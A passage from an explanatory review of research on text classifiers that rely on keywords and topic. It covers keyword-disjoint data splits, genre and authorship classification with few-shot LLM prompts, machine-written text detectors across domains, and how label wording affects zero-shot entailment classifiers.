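where *t* is a small constant. With *t* = 0.0001, the program deletes a word with an average of 0.0004 half the time, and a word with an average of 0.01 nine times out of ten. The words that the network depends on most therefore disappear most often, and it has to learn to manage without them. Since they do remain in some texts, the network can still learn what they indicate. This may be why dropout cost only 0.2 points on the random split of the small IMDB set.

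Adversarial domain training aims to make the BiLSTM classifier represent training and test texts similarly. A second network learns to distinguish the two sets using the BiLSTM's internal representations, while the BiLSTM learns to classify the training texts correctly and make the second network fail. This method requires the test texts but not their labels.

Accuracy fell on all three datasets. It fell further, to 43.5% on the arXiv abstracts, when the network also had to restore damaged texts. Sachan and colleagues don't explain why, but how they built the split suggests a reason. The two sets differ most systematically in their key phrases, which are also the best evidence of the class, so a network that hides the difference may discard that evidence. Making the sets look alike overall also doesn't teach the network that "optical flow" belongs with computer vision and not with robotics.

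### Other reasons for the drop

Sachan and colleagues conclude that text classifiers, including neural networks, rely heavily on keywords. Results on the split support this, but the split changes more than the keywords.

The split is especially hard on keyword classifiers because the phrases were chosen using a bag-of-words model fitted to all the data, including the test texts. It therefore separates the phrases most useful to such a model, which explains some of logistic regression's larger drop. The BiLSTM was not used to choose the phrases, so its drop of 21.3 points on the arXiv abstracts is better evidence of how unseen keywords affect classifiers.

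The test texts may also be harder to classify, whatever the training data. A document that contains none of the chosen phrases has no links in the graph, so step 5 sends it to the test set. The disjoint version of each dataset kept nearly all the documents, so the test sets probably contain many texts without any strong phrase, which would make them difficult to classify. The test abstracts are also shorter, averaging 140 words against 162 in training, while both sets average 153 in the random split. Training a classifier on some of the test texts and testing it on the rest would show whether they are harder. If its accuracy were also low, much of the drop would be due to the difficulty of the texts and not to new phrases. Sachan and colleagues report no such comparison.

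They also built a separate graph for each class, which creates another problem. If each graph held only the documents of its own class, "optical flow" could be absent from the computer-vision training abstracts but present in those on robotics. Training would then give the phrase a negative weight for computer vision, so the classifier would have misleading evidence about it rather than none. With a weight of −0.8, the probability in the earlier example would drop from 0.38 to 0.21.

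Sachan and colleagues made the test easier for the neural networks by training the word vectors on the training and test texts together, so the networks started with useful vectors for the test phrases. A classifier already in use would have no such vector for a term coined after its training.

The gains from word dropout are better evidence that the classifiers rely on keywords, because the test texts stayed the same and only the training changed. Dropout recovered 2.6 of the 21.3 points that the BiLSTM lost on the arXiv abstracts, and 2.9 of the 8.3 points it lost on the small IMDB set. Sachan and colleagues added a second, more general form of dropout at the same time, so these gains are not purely the effect of hiding keywords.

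*ShufText* (2021) shuffled the words of texts that several models had classified correctly. The CNN and LSTM models mostly gave the same label as before, with nearly the same confidence, so they can hardly have been using word order. The pretrained language models BERT and ULMFiT changed their labels more often. Still, in most cases the models' median confidence in shuffled sentences stayed above 0.85.

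### Whether pretrained models still have the problem

All the classifiers in the 2018 experiment predate BERT. Repeats of the same split with BERT or later models are hard to find, so the evidence on newer models comes from related tests. The closest is in *3D-EX* (2023), which fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to recognise which of nine sources a dictionary definition came from. The task was substantially harder when the data was split by vocabulary than when it was split at random.

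Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, tested fine-tuned models on different kinds of reviews from those they were trained on. BERT trained on food reviews was 96.5% accurate on other food reviews, 77.3% on IMDB reviews and 67.6% on single sentences about films. RoBERTa, which is better pretrained, lost less accuracy, scoring 96.9%, 84.1% and 78.5% on the same three sets. BERT lost little in the other direction. When trained on IMDB reviews, it scored 93.5% on those and 92.9% on food reviews. The texts also differ in length and style, so these results don't isolate the effect of keywords.

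Moon and colleagues also tried a remedy similar to the 2018 ones. They trained the model to reconstruct hidden keywords from their context, and penalised confident answers when most of the context was missing. This raised BERT's accuracy from 67.6% to 80.0% when it was trained on food reviews and tested on film sentences. But using only the penalty, with random words in place of keywords, gave 79.5%, so the gain on this pair is weak evidence that choosing keywords matters. In the opposite direction, the choice of words mattered much more. Reconstructing keywords gave 90.1% and reconstructing random words 78.0%, compared with 84.4% for similar training without either.

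Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, built a harder split using models' internal representations of the texts rather than their words. They fine-tuned four BERT-type models to detect hate speech, grouped the texts by these representations, and held out neighbouring groups as the test set. They kept the class proportions the same in the training and test sets. On Reddit comments, F1 for the hateful class was about 82% with random splits and mostly between 0 and 25% with the hardest splits.

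They also set aside a random tenth of the data before splitting, to check whether the training texts caused the failures. On a second dataset, of posts from Twitter and Gab, models trained on the hard split did about as well on this independent tenth as models trained on a random split. The training texts were therefore good enough for ordinary posts, and the models failed only on the held-out region.

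Vocabulary explained only part of these failures. On the Twitter and Gab posts, the drop tended to be smaller when the two sets shared more words, and this correlation (−0.51) accounts for about a quarter of the variation. On Reddit, shared words had no reliable relation to the drop, but the drop tended to be larger when more hate-keyword categories were underrepresented in training (a correlation of 0.47).

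Züfle and colleagues warn that their splits probably underestimate how well models would perform in real use. But deliberately hard splits can also overestimate performance. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared several kinds of split with newly collected data. In four of seven cases, models did better on adversarial splits, which maximise the difference between training and test texts, than on the new data.

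A change of topic may also affect some classes and not others. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025) fine-tuned BioBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, to tell four styles of writing apart, then added texts on three new topics to the test set. Overall F1 rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.89, but F1 for disinformation fell from 0.89 to 0.83. The expanded test set still included familiar topics, so the drop on the new topics alone may have been larger.

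A language model that works from a prompt may have no labelled training set to split. If the prompt includes examples, the model can pick up accidental keywords from them. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that such models rely more on content words and short phrases than on words like "the". In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), language models often relied on various shortcuts, and examples in the prompt did not prevent this. Most of those tests were on entailment, and the models are now at least two years old.

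Pretraining also changes what counts as an unseen word. "Optical flow" may be missing from the labelled examples, but it probably appeared many times in a language model's pretraining text. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested the effect of pretraining vocabulary on benchmarks that require a model to combine familiar parts in new ways. Replacing words with ones absent from pretraining sharply reduced the performance of pretrained models but did not affect models without pretraining. The tasks were not topic classification, but a pretrained classifier could have a similar problem with a newly coined term. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, says that large language models tolerate mild changes in language but can fail abruptly on highly specialised jargon, though it gives no figures.

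## Recognising genre when the topic changes

A text's genre is its purpose and form, such as news report, product review or diary entry. In the keyword-disjoint tests, a phrase like "optical flow" was proper evidence of the class. Topic words should not influence a genre classifier, but in practice they influence it a lot. In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) found that a genre classifier trained on political texts often fails to recognise the same genre in texts about sport or medicine.

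### Changing only the topic of the examples

To measure the effect, Roussinov and Sharoff needed texts whose genre and topic were known. They inferred the genre from the source: Amazon for reviews, Wikipedia for encyclopedic articles, StackExchange for instructions, a newswire archive for news, blogs for personal writing, and a collection of partisan articles for argument. This gave them about 1.7 million texts, over three-quarters of them Amazon reviews.

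The topics came from a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and then scores any text for each group. The model had 25 groups, one of which contains "game", "club", "team" and "players" and is evidently about sport.

For that topic, the test works like this:

1. Rank the documents of each genre by their score for sport.
2. Treat the highest-scoring documents as on-topic, and set some of them aside as test texts.
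3. Treat the lowest-scoring documents as off-topic. They can be about anything except sport.
4. Give the classifier on-topic examples of each genre and measure how well it classifies the test texts.
5. Repeat with off-topic examples and the same test texts.

Because the test texts stay the same, a lower score in step 5 can't be due to harder texts, which could have explained the drop in the keyword-disjoint tests. Each extract is 1,000 characters from a random place in the document, so the classifier can't simply recognise the question at the top of a StackExchange page. Human readers still identified the genre and topic of these extracts about 90% of the time.

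Roussinov and Sharoff found that BERT and similar models were worse at recognising genre when the training texts covered different topics from the test texts. Genre and topic are linked in their corpus, since the reviews lean towards entertainment and the arts, and the news towards markets and politics. A model can therefore learn that "album" indicates a review. To correct this, they generated artificial texts in any genre on any topic, including combinations missing from the training data. Once the training data also contains news reports about albums, the word is less useful as evidence of a review.

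For some topics, adding these texts improved F1 by up to 50%, bringing it close to the score with on-topic training. For others, it made little or no difference. On average, the gap between on-topic and off-topic training narrowed by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

### Five-shot prompts

Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, ran the same test on few-shot classifiers. For each of the 25 topics, they picked two genres at random, gave the model a five-shot prompt, and had it classify ten test texts, five of each genre. They labelled the genres only "Class 1" and "Class 2" in the prompts.

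With the basic prompt, the model had to list at least three differences between the classes and then apply them. A second version limited these to differences in genre or writing style, not topic or length. The detailed version also listed features to look for, such as formality, sentence structure, purpose, and first- or third-person narration. It banned topical content and named about twenty fields, from business to religion, that the model should not mention. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

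| Model | On-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic, basic | Points lost with basic prompt | Off-topic, told to ignore topic | Off-topic, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 13.6 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 8.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 8.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 11.2 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
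| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 10.4 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

With the basic prompt, all six models did worse when the examples were off-topic. GPT-4o fell from first with on-topic examples to fourth with off-topic ones. A BERT model fine-tuned on the same few off-topic examples scored 64.4%, not far below GPT-4o.

Each accuracy in the table comes from about 250 judgements, so its margin of error is roughly 4 points at 90% accuracy and 6 points at 70%. GPT-4o's loss of 21.6 points is far too large to be chance. The 7.2 points it regained with the detailed prompt are less certain, because the margin on a difference between two independent scores of this size is about 8 points. Using the same test texts for both prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the ten texts for a topic share one set of examples, so an unlucky set can spoil all ten judgements. The gain is more credible because the detailed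 prompt improved on the basic one for all six models.

### How five examples mislead a model

The losses are easiest to understand as the result of accidental associations between topic and genre. One prompt in the study contrasted reviews with personal writing. Its examples included a review of a hiking book and a blog post about a child with a hurt arm, and one test text was a review of a Bob Marley album. A simpler, invented version has five examples of each genre, where all the reviews are of books and all the diary entries are about children at home. Its two test texts are both about music. One is a review of an album that the writer's children dance to in the kitchen, and the other is a diary entry about meeting the author of a rock star's biography.

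| Cue | Reviews with it | Diary entries with it | Album review | Diary entry about the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends something | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | yes | no |
| Recounts the writer's day | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | no | yes |
| Mentions a book | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | no | yes |
| Mentions children or home | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | yes | no |

Each of the four cues separates the ten examples perfectly, so nothing in the examples favours style over topic. A model that uses the top two cues classifies both test texts correctly, while one that uses the bottom two gets both wrong. If all ten examples had been about music, words like "album" would have occurred in both classes, and the model would have had to rely on some other difference.

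Such coincidences are common in small samples. Take a feature that occurs in half of all texts, whatever their genre. The chance that it occurs in all five examples of one genre and none of the other is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

so among a thousand independent features of this kind, about two would look like perfect evidence. With 50 examples of each genre, the chance is practically zero. More examples don't help if the link runs through the whole collection, though, as it does between Amazon reviews and entertainment.

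On-topic examples may also help by showing what a music review looks like. Part of the gap could therefore come from missing words, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

When several cues fit the examples, which one a model follows depends partly on the model. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested this on two versions of GPT-3, one of which OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The models then labelled texts where sentiment and topic pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions followed sentiment far more often than topic.

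On an entailment test, the original GPT-3 tended to follow the source of the text rather than entailment. The examples linked each answer to either government documents or fiction. When source and entailment then disagreed, the model's answers matched the source in 87.9% of cases, compared with only 28.7% for the instruction-trained version. Si and colleagues suggest that training on similar tasks may have taught the instruction-trained version which feature to expect. Sentiment is a very common classification task, so it is a more obvious guess than telling diaries from reviews, especially when the labels are only "Class 1" and "Class 2".

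### Why "ignore the topic" was not enough

Telling a model to ignore the topic rules out some wrong cues but doesn't identify the right ones. This instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Accuracy rose another six points when the prompt also listed style features and explained what counts as a topic. Removing the list of style features from this detailed prompt lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 72.8%, and removing the explanation of topical features instead lowered it to 74.4%.

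These differences are eight and four texts out of 250, so they are weak evidence about which part mattered more. Even the larger loss is 44% of the improvement, although Roussinov and colleagues describe the losses as more than half of it. Rewording the prompts changed accuracy by at most about a point.

The Claude models' results complicate this explanation. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 6.4 points, of which 5.2 and 6.0 respectively came from the shorter instruction. Perhaps telling these models that the task was about genre was enough for them to work out which features of style to use.

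The detailed prompt also hints at the genres. Its list includes "sharing personal experiences", "step-by-step advice" and citations of studies, which fit the personal, instruction and encyclopedic genres rather well. Roussinov and colleagues had deliberately withheld class descriptions to test whether a model can generalise from examples alone. Some of the gain may come from telling the model what kinds of text to expect.

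Someone who wants to sort reviews from diary entries can name the two genres in a zero-shot prompt. These experiments don't measure how well that works, because all the prompts contained examples. A zero-shot prompt has no examples whose topic the model could mistake for the genre, though its label descriptions can cause other errors.

### The same advice applied to authorship

Instructions about style can also make results worse. Topic can mislead models in authorship verification too, where they decide whether the same person wrote two texts. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) compared prompts with no guidance, prompts that put writing style above topic, and prompts that named linguistic features. Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Sui Generis*, cite its finding that naming features helped, but found that it made results worse on Latin sermons from the third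 to seventh centuries.

Half of their pairs of passages were by the same author. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 72% accurate with a plain description of the task, 68% when told to ignore topic, 67% when given a list of historically relevant features, and 61% with both additions. Between the plain prompt and the one with both additions, recall for same-author pairs fell from 45% to 22%, while precision stayed near 100%. These figures imply that the model labelled about 23% of pairs "same author" with the plain prompt and only 11% with both additions, when the correct share was 50%. The plain prompt already produced too few matches, and each added instruction reduced them further.

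These prompts contained no labelled examples, so there were no accidental associations from examples to correct. A preacher's favourite themes may also be real evidence of who wrote a sermon. Of the four models Schmidt and colleagues tested, only Gemini was helped by naming features, so the effect of such a prompt needs checking for each model and task.

For models trained on labelled pairs, more varied training data seems to be a better remedy. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) found that a Gemma model, one of Google's open language models, got much worse at authorship verification when the two texts were of different genres. Training it on a mixture of genres recovered much of the loss and worked better than training on the specific combination of genres in the test.

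### Topic and machine-written text

Roussinov and colleagues also used their design to test whether models can recognise machine-written text. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote imitations of news reports, reviews and opinion pieces, on the same topics and in the same style as the originals. The model being tested then had to tell the imitations from the originals.

| Model | On-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic, basic | Points lost with basic prompt | Off-topic, told to ignore topic | Off-topic, detailed |
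|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 17.6 | 68.4 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 14.4 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 8.8 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

GPT-3.5 was no less accurate when the topic changed, but its accuracy was already poor. The detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's off-topic accuracy by 20 points, to slightly above its on-topic score. However, the on-topic score comes from the basic prompt, and better instructions might have raised it too, so the change of topic may still matter.

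The detailed prompt for this task told the model to judge how the texts were written, listed the fields to disregard, and said that the classification should work for any topic. It named no features of style, so a list of features can't explain GPT-4o's improvement here. The detailed prompt may have worked better because it ruled out topic more explicitly than the bare instruction, which was a single sentence, but the study did not test why.

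All the models in both tables date from 2024 or earlier, and neither experiment seems to have been repeated on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer evidence on topic and machine-written text comes from specialised detectors. Many of these are called "zero-shot" because they need no labelled examples, though they don't use label descriptions either. They measure how predictable each word is to a language model, on the assumption that machine-written text is more predictable than human text.

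This assumption can fail badly when the domain changes, because some kinds of text are predictable whoever writes them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assaying the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, compared texts by the 2019 model GPT-2 XL with human texts from the same or another domain. The table shows results for a detector that uses the average log probability of the words. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

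| Machine-written texts | Human texts from same domain | Human texts are stories | Human texts are code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.348 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.444 |
| News | 0.879 | 0.992 | 0.521 |
| Computer code | 0.710 | 0.983 | 0.710 |

Computer code is highly predictable, so the detector usually ranked human-written code as more machine-like than a machine-written story. It separated human-written stories from machine-written code almost perfectly, but largely because it was distinguishing stories from code. Stories and code differ in much more than topic, so this is an extreme case.

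The losses on specialised prose are less consistent. *DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the predictions of two language models, on medical and legal texts. On the legal collection OALC, its AUROC was 0.38 for texts by GPT-4o but 0.98 for texts by DeepSeek-V3. On another legal collection, the scores were 0.95 and nearly 1.00 respectively. Legal language alone can't explain a failure that depends so much on the collection and on the model that wrote the text.

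Chen and colleagues argue that such detectors fail because their language models are unfamiliar with specialised writing. They built a detector around a model adapted to the domain, and it scored 0.99 on the GPT-4o texts in OALC. But a version adapted only to medicine did as well on these texts as one adapted only to law, so knowledge of the field may not have helped.

Results for legal text also conflict. In *WaveDetect* (2026), several zero-shot detectors still performed fairly well on new topics but did much worse on legal text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which uses Chinese texts, found law the easiest of five domains for both zero-shot and trained detectors, while literature and news were generally harder.

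Trained detectors can depend more directly on the vocabulary of their training texts. In *WaveDetect*, two of them averaged an AUROC of about 0.42 on unseen topics, probably because they overfitted to the training vocabulary, according to the paper. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine of ten domains and tested it on the tenth, with the same text-generating models in both. It ranked texts much better than those two detectors, but there was a serious problem with its confidence.

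Across the ten held-out domains, the detector's average AUROC was 0.93, but it gave 60.4% of the human-written texts at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. AUROC was still high because it depends only on the order of the scores, and most machine-written texts scored even higher. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts, the detector caught 58.8% of machine-written ones, compared with 80.1% when the training data included the test domains.

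Shen and colleagues then adapted a second detector with ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain. Combining its scores with those of the original detector raised the catch rate to 69.0%.

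## Zero-shot classifiers and the wording of labels

A zero-shot classifier avoids the accidental associations that caused errors in the five-shot genre tests, but slightly rewording its labels can change its accuracy by ten points or more.

### One text and three label sentences

Yin and colleagues put each label into a template, such as "this text is about ___" for topics or "the people there need ___" for emergencies, so that an entailment model could judge the resulting sentence. Suppose a message from a flooded town reads, "The river came through the whole street last night, and forty families are sleeping in the school gym." The program pairs the message with each label sentence, and the model gives each pair a probability.

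| Label sentence | Probability that it follows |
|---|---|
| The people there need shelter. | 0.74 |
| The people there need water. | 0.31 |
| The people there need medical assistance. | 0.06 |

If only one label can apply, the program picks "shelter". If several can, it accepts every sentence that the model classifies as following from the text, or returns "none" if no sentence qualifies.

The word "shelter" doesn't appear in the message. A reader infers the need from the families sleeping in a gym, while a program that matches related words might choose "water" because of the river. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model inferred the need or matched related words.

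The model learns this judgement from pairs of sentences that people have labelled for entailment. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on three such collections: MNLI, the largest; RTE, which is much smaller; and FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence for or against them. They reduced the labels in all three to "follows" and "does not follow".

A text can belong to a class without entailing the sentence that describes the class. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, tested a request to a voice assistant for a nearby reservation for a party of four. The model trained on MNLI gave the sentence "I want to book a restaurant" a probability of 0.012. With "place" instead of "restaurant", the probability was 0.918. The low score is defensible as a judgement of entailment, since the four people might want to go bowling. But booking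 a restaurant was the only one of the seven labels that fitted, and the model chose "add to playlist" instead.

### Choosing the words of a label

Replacing a one-word label with a definition can make a zero-shot classifier much less accurate. Yin and colleagues replaced each label with its definition from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, so that "sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". On ten topics from Yahoo's question-and-answer site, the three models' accuracy fell from 42.0–44.9% with the label word to 14.5–25.3% with the definition. Guessing would score 10%. Yin and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the definition may fit some questions poorly. For example, a question about football transfer fees is clearly about sports but only remotely about physical exertion.

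Common words seem to make better labels. In the emergency messages, the combined models recognised needs for water, shelter and food well, but did poorly on evacuation, infrastructure and regime change. Yin and colleagues suggest that the first three are easier because their labels are common words, which a system can match to the text more easily, and because those classes are more frequent. Class frequency can't be the whole explanation, since the test set has 289 messages about water and 271 about infrastructure. They also mention rewriting a label in words people would use, such as "the people there are starving" for food, but did not test this.

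Ma and colleagues compared three pairs of label sentences on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models trained on each entailment collection.

| Label sentences | RTE | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is great / terrible. | 52.5 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| The movie is good / bad. | 52.6 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| The person feels good / bad. | 63.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

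The third pair doesn't mention films, yet it worked best for all three models. With the first pair, the models tended to label negative reviews as positive. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because "great" is much more frequent than "terrible" in all three entailment collections. If so, the vocabulary of the entailment data affects the classifier even though that data is unrelated to film reviews.

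The labels used in training also affect how well a model handles new ones. In *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot Text Classification*, Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2023) trained models on nine labelled datasets and tested them on nine others with new labels. The models transferred worst to the datasets whose labels shared the fewest tokens (words or pieces of words) with the training labels. Clarke and colleagues think the models were overfitting to particular labels instead of learning what kind of task they had to do.

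Their BERT model, which processed the text and label together, was 82.9% accurate on requests to a voice assistant but only 28.7% on legal documents and 13.6% on patents. Guessing among the nine patent classes would score about 11% if the classes were equally common. Unfamiliar labels may not be the main cause of the low patent score, because patents are also unlike the training texts, and even a BERT model fine-tuned on patents scored only 64.1%.

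To teach the model about the task, Clarke and colleagues first trained it to recognise whether a text came from a sentiment, intent or topic dataset. Accuracy rose to 44.5% on the legal documents and 19.5% on the patents, but fell from 80.7% to 76.1% on Amazon reviews. A second model, which encoded texts and labels separately, became less accurate on the legal documents after the same training.

A similar experiment by Yin and colleagues also suggests that training labels should resemble the new ones. They trained BERT to match 100,000 Wikipedia articles to their category names. This model beat the combined entailment models on the Yahoo topics, 52.1% to 45.7%, but did worse on the emergency messages, scoring 27.7 to their 38.0. Wikipedia's categories are mostly topics and rarely cover what people need after an earthquake.

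### Five training runs

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI five times, varying the random seed, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They tested each model on entailment and on six classification datasets. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except on the emotion and emergency datasets, where they are weighted F1 scores.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
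| Entailment (MNLI) | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Yahoo, 10 topics | 26.9 | 39.0 | 50.2 |
| AG News, 4 topics | 50.0 | 63.7 | 77.7 |
| Voice-assistant requests, 7 intents | 68.4 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| SST-2, 2 classes | 66.1 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Emotions | 15.7 | 18.1 | 20.5 |
| Emergencies | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.7 |

The five models were almost equally good at entailment, but the best was nearly twice as accurate as the worst on the Yahoo topics. A researcher could not have used their entailment scores to tell which would classify topics well. MNLI training rewards any method that gets its sentence pairs right, and evidently several methods do so but perform very differently on news stories.

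Models trained on the smaller RTE collection varied even more relative to their average. Five runs scored between 11.2% and 28.6% on the Yahoo topics, while the RTE model that Yin and colleagues released scored 43.8%. A published score from one run may therefore be hard to reproduce.

The spread narrowed when Ma and colleagues chose each run's stopping point by its accuracy on some topics and tested it on the others. Scores on the held-out Yahoo topics then ranged from 44.2% to 51.7%. But choosing the stopping point this way requires labelled examples from a similar task, which zero-shot classification is meant to avoid.

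This instability shows that a good entailment score doesn't guarantee good topic classification, whatever method the model uses. It is not evidence that the models match words.

Ma and colleagues also tested BERT without any entailment training. Its pretraining had included predicting whether one passage follows another in a document, so they used that prediction to score the label sentences. With the label sentence placed first, BERT scored 53.1% on the Yahoo topics and 78.3% on AG News, slightly above the best of the five MNLI runs on each. They think BERT had already learned which passages belong together, and that fine-tuning on entailment may have weakened this. On emotions, it did worse than the average MNLI run.

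Newer entailment models can still differ widely on one dataset even when their average scores are nearly the same. Aarab trained two versions of DeBERTa-v3-large on the same five entailment collections. The two-way version chose between "follows" and "does not follow", and the three-way version chose among entailment, neutral and contradiction. Their average macro F1 over 22 datasets was 0.59 and 0.60, but on the Yahoo topics they scored 0.53 and 0.28. The three-way version was also much worse on Yahoo for ModernBERT-large, but it was better for BERT-large.

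Aarab also found that entailment models that scored higher on entailment were generally better at classification. This fits the five runs, because he compared models of quite different ability and averaged over many datasets. Entailment scores can separate strong models from weak ones without predicting how a particular model will do on a particular set of labels.

### Shuffling the words

Ma and colleagues shuffled the words of each text to see how much the models relied on individual words. Each cell in the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of texts that kept the same label.

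| Entailment training | Yahoo | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | +1.6, 54.8% | +2.7, 84.9% | −6.4, 84.4% |
| FEVER | −7.2, 64.6% | +0.5, 90.6% | −9.5, 82.3% |
| RTE | −2.0, 77.5% | +0.3, 90.0% | +0.6, 94.5% |

With the words of AG News texts shuffled, the MNLI model kept about 85% of its labels and became slightly more accurate, so it can't have needed word order to recognise news topics. This is only a mild criticism, because a shuffled football report is still recognisably about football, and a good bag-of-words classifier would keep all its labels. The result also leaves open whether the model relied on the label word itself or on associations between "sports" and words such as "striker" and "penalty". Such associations would help it cope with new vocabulary.

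On Yahoo, changing the word order led the same model to change its label for almost half of the texts, but had little effect on its overall accuracy.

A model's labels can also stay mostly unchanged because it gives nearly every input the same one. The RTE model kept 94.5% of its labels on SST-2 after shuffling, but its accuracy beforehand was 52.5%, close to the 50.9% from always choosing the more common class.

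Order matters more for sentiment. The MNLI model lost 6.4 points on SST-2, more than a third of its lead over a baseline that always chooses the more common class.

### Training against word overlap

Entailment models often predict that a sentence follows from a text because the text contains all its words. A test called HANS checks for this with pairs like "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". The MNLI model scored 53.0%, close to guessing, because it labeled nearly every pair "follows".

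Ma and colleagues tried three ways of training the model to stop doing this. The first adds training pairs with rearranged sentences. The other two use a second model whose only input is word overlap. Reweighting gives less weight to the pairs this second model gets right. The last method combines the two models during training, so that the main one learns mostly what word overlap can't explain. Accuracies are in per cent.

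| Training | HANS | Yahoo | AG News | SST-2 | Voice requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0 | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Rearranged sentences added | 67.3 | 47.3 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| Reweighted pairs | 64.5 | 43.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| Combined with overlap model | 65.4 | 48.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 72.7 |

All three methods improved the HANS score, but none improved topic classification, probably because they corrected a different kind of word matching. In HANS, every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but a news story about a game may not contain the word "sports". This training could therefore leave intact a topic classifier's wrong associations between words in the text and words in the label.

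The comparison is also too noisy to rule out a moderate benefit. The ordinary model's 49.1% on Yahoo was near the top of the range for its five runs, which averaged 39.0%, so a better method could still have scored lower. Ma and colleagues describe the results as generally negative. However, adding rearranged sentences gave 73.1% on SST-2, higher than any of the ordinary model's five runs.

Changing one word at a time gives more direct evidence of word matching. The FEVER model failed to recognise "rate current essay a zero" as a request to rate a book, giving that label a probability of 0.14. With "five" in place of "zero", the probability was 0.76. In FEVER, the evidence refutes the claim in 407 pairs containing "zero" and supports it in only 122. The model had apparently learned an accidental association between "zero" and sentences that do not follow.

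The RTE model gave the "rate a book" label a probability of 0.925 when the request was about a "novel", but 0.001 when it was about a "saga", a less common word for a book. All three models labelled a request to "book a bakery for lebanese" as rating a book, matching the verb "book" to the noun in the label sentence. Ma and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate errors and don't say how common such errors are.

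### Labels with a head start

A prompted language model's answer depends on more than the text. Some answers are more probable regardless of the text, perhaps because the label word is common or because the model tends to choose option A over option B. The domain's vocabulary can also bias the model towards a label. Reviews of horror films often contain "blood", "killer" and "scream", which could make "negative" more probable even when the reviewer liked the film.

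Other zero-shot classifiers can favour a label too, and some of Aarab's results are extreme. BART-large-MNLI, a widely used entailment model from 2020, had a macro F1 of 0.08 at detecting threats in Wikipedia comments. Its recall, averaged over the two classes, was 0.52, and a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.50. Since threats are rare, these scores mean it labelled nearly every comment a threat.

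Fei and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, correct for these preferences by measuring them on text that means nothing. The correction takes four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled texts from the new domain.
2. Make several nonsense texts by drawing words from them at random.
3. Put the nonsense texts through the same prompt and average the probability of each label.
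4. Divide each label's probability for a real text by this average, and choose the label with the highest result.

As a formula, this is

corrected score = p(label | text) / p̄(label)

where p̄ is the average from step 3. Suppose a horror fan writes that "the killer's last scream is worth the ticket", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.60. The figures below are invented.

| | Positive | Negative |
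|---|---|---|
| The review | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Random general words | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Review ÷ general words | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Random words from horror reviews | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Review ÷ horror words | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The classifier gives "negative" a slightly higher probability than "positive" when the input is random general words, and correcting for this doesn't change the label. With random words from horror reviews, the gap is much larger, and dividing by the probabilities for those words changes the label to "positive". A harsh review with a probability of 0.90 for "negative" would still be labeled "negative" after this correction, with scores of 1.20 for "negative" and 0.40 for "positive".

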